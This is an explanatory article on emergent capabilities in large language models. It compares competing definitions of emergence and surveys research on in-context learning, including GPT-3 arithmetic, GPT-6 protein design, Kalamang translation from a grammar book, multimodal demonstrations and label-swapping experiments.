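# Emergent capabilities of large AI models: in-context learning, analogical reasoning and the limits of prediction

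## What counts as an emergent capability

An emergent capability, in the sense most common in AI research, is an ability that small models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. The models in question are foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data, such as text or images from the web, and then put to many uses without training them separately for each one. Yet such a model can often learn an unfamiliar task from two or three examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, or solve an analogy such as "abcd becomes abce; what does ijkl become?", even when the alphabet is invented.

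The term "emergent" spread in AI research after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases. The paper has more than 5,500 citations, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, but it has also drawn much dissent. Some researchers suspect that the sudden jumps in performance come from the way tests are scored, and others object that the word means something else in the sciences it came from. Predicting which abilities a model will have after it is made bigger and trained longer is also a separate problem from predicting how a finished model will respond when a user changes a few words of the input, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second.

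### From tokens to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary as the possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. A token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets.

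Suppose that after "123 + 456 =" a model gives the candidates 579, 589 and 580 logits of 3, 2 and 0, and all other candidates far lower ones. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are roughly 70%, 26% and 4%. Greedy decoding always picks the top candidate, so it outputs 579. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it outputs the wrong sum 589 in about one run in four. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of 579 to about 88%. The difference between the two highest logits, here 1, is called the logit margin. After choosing a token, the program appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to choose the next one.

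Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which units called attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a vector called a query at the current position and compares it with a key vector at each earlier position. It then copies a weighted mixture of the information at the earlier positions to the current one, with larger weights for closer matches. This is how the digits of both numbers in the sum above can reach the position after the equals sign, where the model has to produce an answer.

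The logits are useless at first because the network's parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), start out random. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the parameters step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so it falls as predictions improve. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token. This objective has no separate term for arithmetic, translation or analogy, so if the model learns any of these, it is because they help it predict text.

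### A smooth curve and a sudden skill

Pretraining loss falls very regularly as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the most widely used formula for it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains at any scale, because text is never fully predictable from what came before. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as parameters are added. B and b play the same roles in the third term, which is the extra loss from having finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 to their own training runs. With those values, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about a fifth. Wei and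 colleagues point out that scaling curves of this general kind hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The formula gives only the average loss. Nobody would have guessed from the loss curve how accurately the largest GPT-3 model would add three-digit numbers. OpenAI described GPT-3, a family of language models, in 2020 and trained each size on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 2.13 at 6.7 billion parameters, 2.09 at 13 billion and 2.00 at 175 billion. (The constants come from a different body of text, so only the size of the change matters here.) The typical probability of the right next token therefore rises from about 12% to 13.5%. Over the same range, accuracy on three-digit addition went from 1% to 8% and then to 80%, according to figures that *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) takes from a survey of the field.

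### Four definitions

The oldest definition still in use comes from physics. In "More Is Different" (1972), Philip Anderson argued that large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would derive from the laws for a few, and that each level of organisation needs its own concepts. He accepted that everything obeys the laws of elementary particles, but disagreed with colleagues who thought that anyone who knew those laws could, in principle, reconstruct the rest of science from them. For example, the laws governing a crystal's atoms are the same at every point in space, but the atoms settle into a lattice, where some points differ from others. Emergence in this sense covers any collective property of many interacting parts, whether it appears gradually or suddenly, but excludes mere sums, such as the weight of a heap of sand. Predicting the higher level from its parts usually fails,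 but scientists can study its regularities directly.

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford gave the word a different meaning for AI in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They call behaviour emergent when training induces it implicitly and no one has constructed it explicitly. In their account, the method for a task emerges from examples in early machine learning, features also emerge in deep learning, and whole functions such as in-context learning then emerge in foundation models. This definition clearly excludes only behaviour that an engineer wrote by hand. It does not require smaller models to fail or anyone to be surprised. A skill that improves smoothly and as expected still qualifies, so the label does not indicate whether a skill was predictable.

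A skill that developers deliberately trained is harder to classify. Training a network on sums produces an internal procedure that no engineer wrote, so the skill is emergent under a literal reading of the definition. Many researchers reserve the word for abilities that a model was not explicitly trained in. Krakauer and colleagues list studies of numerical understanding, legal reasoning and analogy that use this stricter sense.

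Wei and colleagues, who include Bommasani, use a much narrower definition. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". In practice, they plot a test score against the computation used in training and look for a curve that stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. This excludes abilities that improve steadily and abilities that small models already have. The definition also covers prompting techniques that help only large models. For instance, asking a model to write out intermediate steps before answering beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters.

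Unpredictability is part of this definition. The argument is that one cannot extrapolate from small models because they show no sign of the capability. The paper's best example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault and proposed training a different kind of model. Google then scaled PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, to 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance, which showed that GPT-3's own developers had misjudged what more scale would do.

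An ability's absence in smaller models is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it looks, because it shows only that one score, on one series of models, did not reveal the ability in advance. Wei and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the threshold for emergence is "not an immutable property of the ability" and that better training data may lower it. An ability can therefore be emergent in one family of models and not in another, so emergence does not depend on the ability alone.

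Later writers tend to put more stress on suddenness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses almost the same definition but adds the word "suddenly". Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, likewise describe abilities that appear abruptly rather than gradually. Their survey, which is the source of the addition figures, covers around 100 papers, most of which treat emergence as a discontinuous jump. But Berti and colleagues found these papers by searching Google Scholar for the phrase "Emergent Abilities". A search for Wei's phrase will mostly find people who use it in Wei's way, so the majority is weak evidence that the definition is a good one.

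Krakauer and two colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, think almost the whole discussion has lost the point of Anderson's essay. Their example is water, which can be described by the position and momentum of every molecule or by fluid dynamics, which needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure and still predicts the flow. On their account, emergence is the appearance of an organisation that permits such a compact description, which "screens off" the microscopic detail because that detail no longer helps with prediction. A jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. They name five kinds of evidence for it: a new organisation that comes with scale, a phase transition, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and generalisation from one task to others.

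Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if observers could not foresee it, whereas Krakauer and colleagues argue that emergence makes a system predictable once someone has found the right high-level variables.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the structure comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals and fluids, simple parts following simple rules produce order by themselves. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, extract their structure from a rich environment. Because training sets every parameter of a language model individually, they argue, it may simply have programmed in good performance, which is therefore poor evidence of emergence. Similarly, a program that works only when its last loop is in place goes from useless to perfect in one step, but no one would call that emergent. Showing emergence in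 a trained network requires looking inside it and finding the compact description it uses.

Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT as a possible case of emergence. Li and colleagues (2023) trained this small transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence that the network uses this representation weak, which seems too harsh. When Li and colleagues altered the representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered position, which is fairly direct causal evidence. Krakauer and colleagues raise a stronger doubt by pointing to later work, which suggested that the "board" might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb. In that case, the representation is less compressed than it first appeared.

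Krakauer and colleagues would credit a model that passes this test only with an emergent capability, not with emergent intelligence. They define emergent intelligence as using compact concepts internally to solve a broad range of problems. Analogy carries these concepts from one field to another, as when physicists extended the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic but has no such intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues regard emergent intelligence as unproven in language models, and they emphasize that human understanding does more with less, while training takes enormous amounts of data and energy to build up capability.

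The distinction is useful, since a test score alone cannot show how a model got its answers. The demand for economy is less convincing, because it would rule out a system that understood everything but used a lot of energy. Krakauer and colleagues also argue that a spoken instruction can reorganise a person's neural representation of a task within minutes, whereas a monkey needs laborious training, and that no one has demonstrated anything similar in a language model. But a prompt also changes what a model does without retraining, so in-context learning is at least a candidate for a similar effect.

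### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction among their clearest cases and date their emergence in GPT-3 to the 13-billion-parameter model, which had 8% accuracy. Their definition counts an ability as present when accuracy is well above chance, and a blind guess at such a sum is right at best about one time in a thousand. If the definition required accuracy high enough for practical use, the threshold would fall between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

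The threshold also varied with the model and the method. On a mixed arithmetic test, Google's LaMDA rose above chance only at 68 billion parameters, about five times the size at which GPT-3 did. But when researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models, training them further to write out their working, writing out the steps began to help with eight-digit addition at just 40 million parameters. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is therefore emergent by Wei's definition, but the claim applies only to pretrained models that get a few worked examples and must answer immediately.

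GPT-3's ability to add is clearly emergent by Bommasani's definition, because no one programmed it to add or trained it specifically to do arithmetic. It could have memorised the answers, so Brown and colleagues, who introduced the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), searched the training text for their test problems and found 17 of 2,000 addition problems. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, as one would expect if the model were computing the sums.

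Anderson's sense of emergence fits too, but loosely. The network as a whole can add numbers although no single parameter can, and the same is true of nearly everything a network can do. The comparison with crystals is also strained, because GPT-3's parameters, unlike the atoms in a crystal, are not interchangeable.

The accuracy figures don't settle whether GPT-3's arithmetic is emergent under the Krakauer definition. It would be if the network contained a compact procedure, such as one part that adds digits and another that handles the carry, that let an observer predict both the right answers and the mistakes without following billions of parameters. The carrying errors may be a sign of such a procedure, but a patchwork of half-remembered sums and local tricks could produce similar errors, and only work on the network's internals can distinguish the two. Even with a clean adding procedure,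 GPT-3 would be like a calculator, capable but not yet intelligent.

### Protein design in GPT-6

Addition is a simple, old example, and protein design is a much newer one. OpenAI described it in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a common design task is to invent a small protein that sticks to a chosen target. Biologists had come to rely on specialised AI models for this, but the GPT-6 models are general-purpose and produced their designs through reasoning and ordinary computer code.

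In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for binders to five human proteins, and OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, made and tested 322 of the designs. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports evidence of binding for 35 of them, or 10.9%. Eighteen of the 35 were for a single target, IL-17A, and only one was for the hardest, TrkA. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, compared the result with the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported in their original paper. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments.

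Whether the ability is emergent depends on which ability is meant. In that experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, selected the candidates to make. In a second round, the GPT models wrote sequences themselves for structures that already existed. The results were much better, with 128 of 182 redesigned antibody fragments still binding their target in one set and 179 of 272 in another. Proposing a new shape and rewriting a known protein are different skills, and one could be emergent without the other.

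The ability again counts as emergent in Anderson's sense, but that is not very informative. Wei's sense requires smaller GPT models, trained in the same way and given the same task, to fail at it, and comparisons with specialised systems cannot show this. OpenAI did compare two of its own models on MotifBench, a computational test of designing proteins around a given structural feature. 凤凰网 reports 43.7% for the company's latest internal model and 27.8% for RFdiffusion, with GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion. The internal model is substantially better than GPT-6.2, but both already had the skill, so the comparison doesn't show whether there was a threshold. Newer models also differ from older ones in their data and later training as well as in size. Showing that the ability could not have been extrapolated would also require a forecast from the smaller models that turned out to be wrong.

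Under Bommasani's wording, protein design in GPT-6 is emergent as long as no one hand-coded it. A stricter reading requires that no one trained the model for it, which depends on how GPT-6 was trained. There is one piece of outside evidence on this. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Xinming Tu, 2026) tested whether language models can predict the next amino acid in 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, all from families that almost nobody has written about. Tu gave each model the beginning of a real protein and then a shuffled copy. Any advantage on the real protein must come from having learned how such sequences are ordered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did 45 percentage points better on the real proteins than on the shuffled copies, and its advantage grew with the number of known sequences in a family, as one would expect if it had learned from a sequence database.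 The four GPT-6 models tested did between 0.6 and 2.9 points better on the real proteins.

So GPT-6 probably did not learn protein design by reading sequence databases in bulk. Tu's test does not rule out learning from files of three-dimensional structures, from scientific papers in which designers explain their methods, or from reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a finished language model for good outputs. OpenAI could have set GPT-6 thousands of design problems and used a structure predictor to grade its answers, and the model would still do badly on obscure bacterial sequences. Memorization is another possibility. Faisal notes that OpenAI acknowledges some benchmark scores may partly reflect it, since the test structures were public. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo team had also reported binders to all five laboratory targets in 2024. Comparing the 35 successful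 designs with every published binder would help to show how much is new.

The Krakauer definition raises a different difficulty, because code running outside the network does some of the work. For the target IL-7Rα, GPT-6.2 first proposed ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow it. The proposals may have come from a compact internal representation of how proteins bind, or from recall of similar cases in the literature, while the code handled the geometry. A general internal theory of folding seems less likely, because OpenAI's best internal model averaged only 0.38 when predicting a protein's structure from its sequence alone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93.

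OpenAI could settle most of this by disclosing how much protein data went into pretraining, whether any later stage rewarded design or related tasks, and how smaller models with the same training perform. The second matters most, because if GPT-6 practiced designing binders, its skill was trained, and the failure of an earlier model without that practice would not make the skill emergent in Wei's sense either.

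## What models learn from examples in the prompt

Outsiders cannot easily check whether GPT-6 practised designing proteins. They can avoid that problem by inventing a task that exists only in the prompt, such as this one:

```
belom -> quil
stirak -> zorp
gandak -> zorp
fidrom -> quil
plesom -> quil
norak -> zorp
trevom ->
```

The correct continuation is "quil", because words ending in -om take one label and words ending in -ak take the other. The words and labels are meaningless, so a model can learn the pairing only from the six examples, which researchers call demonstrations. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a longer prompt of this kind, with twelve demonstrations of three invented words each, and scores the model on its prediction of the token after the last arrow.

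The demonstrations change the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each prompt, but not its weights. Attention heads carry information from all six demonstrations to the last arrow, and if the model has picked up the pattern, "quil" gets a higher logit there than "zorp". Without the demonstrations, the same weights would give "quil" almost no probability. The effect ends with the prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect persists. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore describes in-context learning as learning but not training.

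### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced the standard way of testing this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model got only an instruction, and in the one-shot condition, an instruction and one demonstration. In the few-shot condition, it got as many demonstrations as would fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

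Across 42 benchmarks, average zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure, but they found the same pattern on many individual tasks and suggested that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. The pattern is clear in their arithmetic results, which the table gives as the percentage of sums each model got exactly right. The few-shot prompts contained 50 demonstrations.

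| Parameters | Two-digit addition, zero-shot | Two-digit, one-shot | Two-digit, few-shot | Three-digit addition, zero-shot | Three-digit, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.70 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.65 | 0.55 | 4.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 0.70 | 3.15 | 3.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.85 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.10 | 12.1 | 8.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
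| 6.7 billion | 2.54 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 1.40 | 8.40 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 34.2 | 80.4 |

Putting 50 solved examples of two-digit addition in the prompt raised accuracy by less than 4 percentage points for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and by 40 points for one with 13 billion. The gain was only 23 points for the largest model, but only because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The 13-billion-parameter model did much better with one example than with 50, so more examples did not always help.

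GPT-3's training text contained many sums, so Brown and colleagues also tested it on word puzzles they had made up. In one, they put a random symbol or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original. The largest model solved 8% of these with no demonstrations, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. These puzzles are harder for GPT-3 than they look, because its tokens are mostly chunks of several letters. No size of GPT-3 could reverse the letters of a word, even with a hundred demonstrations.

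Brown and colleagues took the low zero-shot scores as a sign that the model was learning the puzzles from the prompt, since such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web. That is plausible, but a zero-shot failure can also mean that the instruction was unclear. Experiments that give the demonstrations wrong labels are a more direct test. Demonstrations did little for some ordinary language tasks. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one statement follows from another, the largest model reached about 37% in the easiest round, where guessing would give 33%.

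### Hundreds of demonstrations

Developers have since enlarged context windows to 128,000 tokens in GPT-4o and a million in Gemini 1.5. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues used the extra room to put hundreds or thousands of demonstrations in one prompt. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that they and others found substantial improvements over few-shot prompting on a variety of tasks. Some of these prompts contained an entire dataset, according to *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025). Such a prompt serves much the same purpose as fine-tuning on that dataset, but the model has to process the whole dataset again for each new prompt.

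Whether more demonstrations help depends on the task and the model. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 mathematics problems with full solutions as demonstrations. On simpler tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic, accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations. On mathematics, extra demonstrations often made ordinary models less accurate, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, kept improving. Qwen3-14B got 66% of geometry problems right with 16 demonstrations and 73% with 128, while writing about a quarter less reasoning per problem.

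Chung and colleagues think that reasoning models extract a procedure from the solutions instead of looking for a similar problem to copy. Their best evidence is that demonstrations chosen to closely resemble each test question helped with the bank questions but hurt on mathematics, where two problems can share their wording but need different methods. They also switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning while keeping all 128 solutions in the prompt, and its geometry score fell back to 66%. This is weaker evidence, because reasoning would probably help with geometry even without demonstrations.

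### Translating Kalamang from a book

School mathematics is common in the training text of any language model. Tanzer and colleagues (2024) wanted a task that training text barely covers, so they chose Kalamang, a newly documented language of Indonesia. Their test, Machine Translation from One Book, puts a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentences with translations in the prompt. The model then translates 50 new sentences in each direction. The full-book version in *Cartridges++* (2026) is a single document of 138,435 tokens. The usual score is chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a human one.

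*MiniMax-01* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax's report on its own model, compared six models on translation into Kalamang. GPT-4o's chrF score rose from 9.9 with no material to 54.3 with half the book. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 16.8 to 53.7, and then to 57.9 with the whole book. MiniMax's model went from 6.0 to 51.7 with half the book and gained nothing from the second half, while Qwen-Long got slightly worse with it. Because its competitors had higher starting scores, MiniMax suspected that they had trained on Kalamang data. They may have, but names and chance overlaps in spelling also raise chrF scores, so a starting score of 17 is weak evidence. Whether or not they had, the prompt added roughly 30 to 45 points.

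The test's name suggests that the models learned the language's grammar from the book. To check this, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's translated examples from its explanations and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part on its own. They used chrF++, a variant of chrF that takes word order into account, so their scores are not comparable with MiniMax's.

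| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples matching the words of each sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of its benefit. The whole book is slightly better than the examples alone for translating into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues found that scores closely followed the share of the test vocabulary in the prompt, and the whole book contains more of those words. Choosing a few examples to fit each sentence worked better than the whole book, with less than a hundredth of the text. A small translation model fine-tuned on the book's examples scored 34.2 into Kalamang,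 about the same as Gemini with the whole book. Gemini apparently looked up words and imitated sentence patterns, and made little use of the stated rules. The explanations alone doubled its score compared with having no material, but they contain Kalamang words too.

Later work suggests that models can apply a written grammar if it is short. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on artificial languages defined completely by rules in the prompt. Some models did well when the grammar was a few hundred words long, but accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew towards the several thousand words that a human language would need. Results for real languages are also mixed. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes a follow-up on 16 languages in which models given a dictionary and a full grammar produced "almost usable" translations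 into English from languages such as Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang.

Developers can also train a model to make better use of such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model prompts with dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages, and rewarded it according to the chrF score of its translations. The model trained on other languages but not Kalamang, yet its score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training languages reached 28.6. Across five unfamiliar languages, the rewarded model averaged 27 and the fine-tuned one 9, although the fine-tuned model was better on languages it had trained on. The prompts always mixed several kinds of help, so the experiment cannot show whether the model learned to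 use grammar. It does show that in-context learning can be trained, and when it is, it is no longer emergent on the stricter reading of Bommasani's definition.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of whether models can learn new knowledge from the prompt. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents, such as the laws of a fictional country, the manual for a new product or data from an experiment. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the documents, the success rate was under 1%, so memory was almost no help. The hardest tasks, which required inferring a law from data or simulating a complex environment, had a success rate of 11.8%. Models made many of their errors because they ignored information in the documents.

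These scores date from February 2026 and exclude the stronger models released since. Tasks also have about 17 grading criteria on average, so a failed answer may still meet most of them. Still, the difficulty does not seem to come simply from how developers arrange the material. In July, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reported that twelve existing methods for helping models learn from documents did little better than putting everything in the prompt.

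### Images and video

DeepMind's *Flamingo* (2022) extended few-shot prompting to images. Prompts for such models can alternate pictures and text, for example several captioned photographs followed by one that needs a caption. Captioning is a poor test of whether a model learns from the examples, because it can write captions without them. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes tasks like captioning from tasks that are undefined without examples, such as working out which operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for.

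Multimodal models in 2025 often used the text of the examples in the prompt and neglected the pictures. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) found this in seven models they tested on captioning. They also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, could make it rely less on the examples. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025) reports the same problem and adds that standard benchmarks tend to hide it, because scores can improve on tasks that don't require understanding the example pictures.

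Newer models do better, at least when the demonstrations direct them to something they can already see. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, edited pictures to contradict common knowledge. For example, a model often answers two when asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock. Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model by 27 percentage points on edited pictures and by only 3 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the demonstrations taught more than the answer format, which should have helped about equally on both. Overall accuracy also rose by between 9.7 and 30.3 points in all five model families they tested at around 30 billion parameters.

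The demonstrations included edited pictures, so part of what they conveyed may have been just that the obvious answer could be wrong. They could not give the model visual abilities it lacked. In the counting task, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved by 33 points on edited animals but got 7 points worse on normal ones. It had apparently stopped relying on what it had learned in training about peacocks and started counting, which it did unreliably. In the task of identifying which direction an object was facing, demonstrations made the 8-billion-parameter version worse on edited pictures.

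Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Video models are in-context learners* that video generators can learn from examples too. They tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. One task was a colour change they had devised. Each pixel's new red value was 255 minus its old blue value, green stayed the same, and the new blue value was the old red value plus 128, wrapping round at 256. The prompt stated this rule in full, but without an example Omni usually did worse than if it had left the picture unchanged. One example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts for still images, and four reduced it further in 28 of them.

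An example showing only a finished picture helped Omni almost as much as a before-and-after pair. A finished picture cannot show which old colour became which new one, so much of the benefit must have come from seeing what the result should look like rather than from working out the rule. The gains on reasoning tasks were smaller and less consistent. Across 50 assorted visual puzzles, five examples produced an improvement too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

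In-context learning from images and video remains weaker than from text. Language models can improve steadily with hundreds of examples on simple sorting tasks, but on some video tasks error was lowest with one to three examples and rose as more were added. Hochlehnert and colleagues often saw video models blend objects or movements from different examples into one video. Some layouts also fit all the examples into a single frame, which left fewer pixels for each.

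### Are emergent abilities just in-context learning?

Many of the tests in which abilities seem to emerge with scale include demonstrations. A larger model could therefore score much higher because it uses the demonstrations better, not because it has gained a new ability in, say, logic. Lu and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, arguing that most reported emergent abilities are a combination of in-context learning, memory of the training text and skill with language.

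Berti and colleagues' survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describes experiments by Lu and colleagues, who tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. They tried to separate the effects of demonstrations, instruction tuning and prompts that ask for intermediate steps. Without demonstrations, the models showed no emergent abilities and did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks. One exception, Hindu Knowledge, depends on remembered facts. The other, Nonsense Word Grammar, tests whether a model can handle the grammar of made-up words, which is a language skill rather than a form of reasoning. Instruction tuning generally improved performance, but Lu and colleagues concluded that it had not produced genuine reasoning.

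These experiments are good evidence that demonstrations had inflated many claims about what scale alone could do. The general conclusion is less secure, and GPT-3's arithmetic results fit it badly. Without instruction tuning or demonstrations, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1.4% at 13 billion parameters to 34.2% at 175 billion. Memorization is unlikely to explain the increase, because Brown and colleagues found few of the test sums in the training text. The increase is a case of emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense, and it does not depend on demonstrations.

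Later models are a bigger problem for the thesis. In MiniMax's report, eight models scored between 94.8% and 96.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no solved examples, and each model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Berti and colleagues also cite OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that scored 87.7% on doctoral-level science questions. Reasoning models add to their own context as they work, but they add their work on the current problem, not solved examples from a user.

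Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning lets a model use its in-context learning implicitly, by connecting a plain instruction with the kind of task that demonstrations would otherwise specify. If so, a tuned model's success without demonstrations doesn't count against their theory. Developers do train models on large numbers of solved problems, so something like this probably happens. But almost any zero-shot success could then count as hidden in-context learning, and the theory would rule out very little. The fairest tests, such as GPT-3's addition of three-digit numbers, use models without instruction tuning.

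Even where the thesis is right, it doesn't fully explain why abilities appear suddenly, because the ability to learn from a prompt can itself appear quite suddenly as models grow. With one demonstration, GPT-3's accuracy at deleting the inserted symbols rose from 7% at 13 billion parameters to 45% at 175 billion.

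## Recalling a known task or learning a new one

Larger models gain more from demonstrations, but a higher score does not show that the demonstrations taught the task. A language model has been trained on enough film reviews to recognise a hostile one without demonstrations. The demonstrations may only indicate which of many familiar tasks to do and how to write the answer. Researchers can test this by mislabelling the demonstrations. A model that learns the task from the demonstrations should then do badly, while one that only recognises a familiar task should do about as well as before.

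### Random labels and swapped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and drew their labels at random from the possible answers. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on as many as 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. In nearly every case, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones. Some models kept more than 90% of the benefit of demonstrations even when every label was wrong, although GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification.

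Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The models apparently used the demonstrations to identify the kind of input text, the possible answers and their format. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up which inputs go with which labels.

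Their averages include some exceptions. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that random labels substantially hurt performance on almost every dataset when the demonstrations closely resembled the test question, which suggests that models do use the label of a near match.

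In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the prompt, marking every positive review negative and every negative one positive, but scored the answers against the normal labels. A model that ignored the demonstrations would keep its accuracy, while one that followed them perfectly would fall towards 0%. With 16 demonstrations per class, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed. The largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance, as if it had dropped the normal labelling without learning the swapped one.

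The two results are compatible. When there are only two possible labels, random ones are right about half the time, so they contain no alternative rule to follow. Swapping the labels creates such a rule, but only the stronger models followed it. GPT-3, the largest model Min and colleagues tested, did not, so their finding is weak evidence about what a stronger model can learn from consistent demonstrations.

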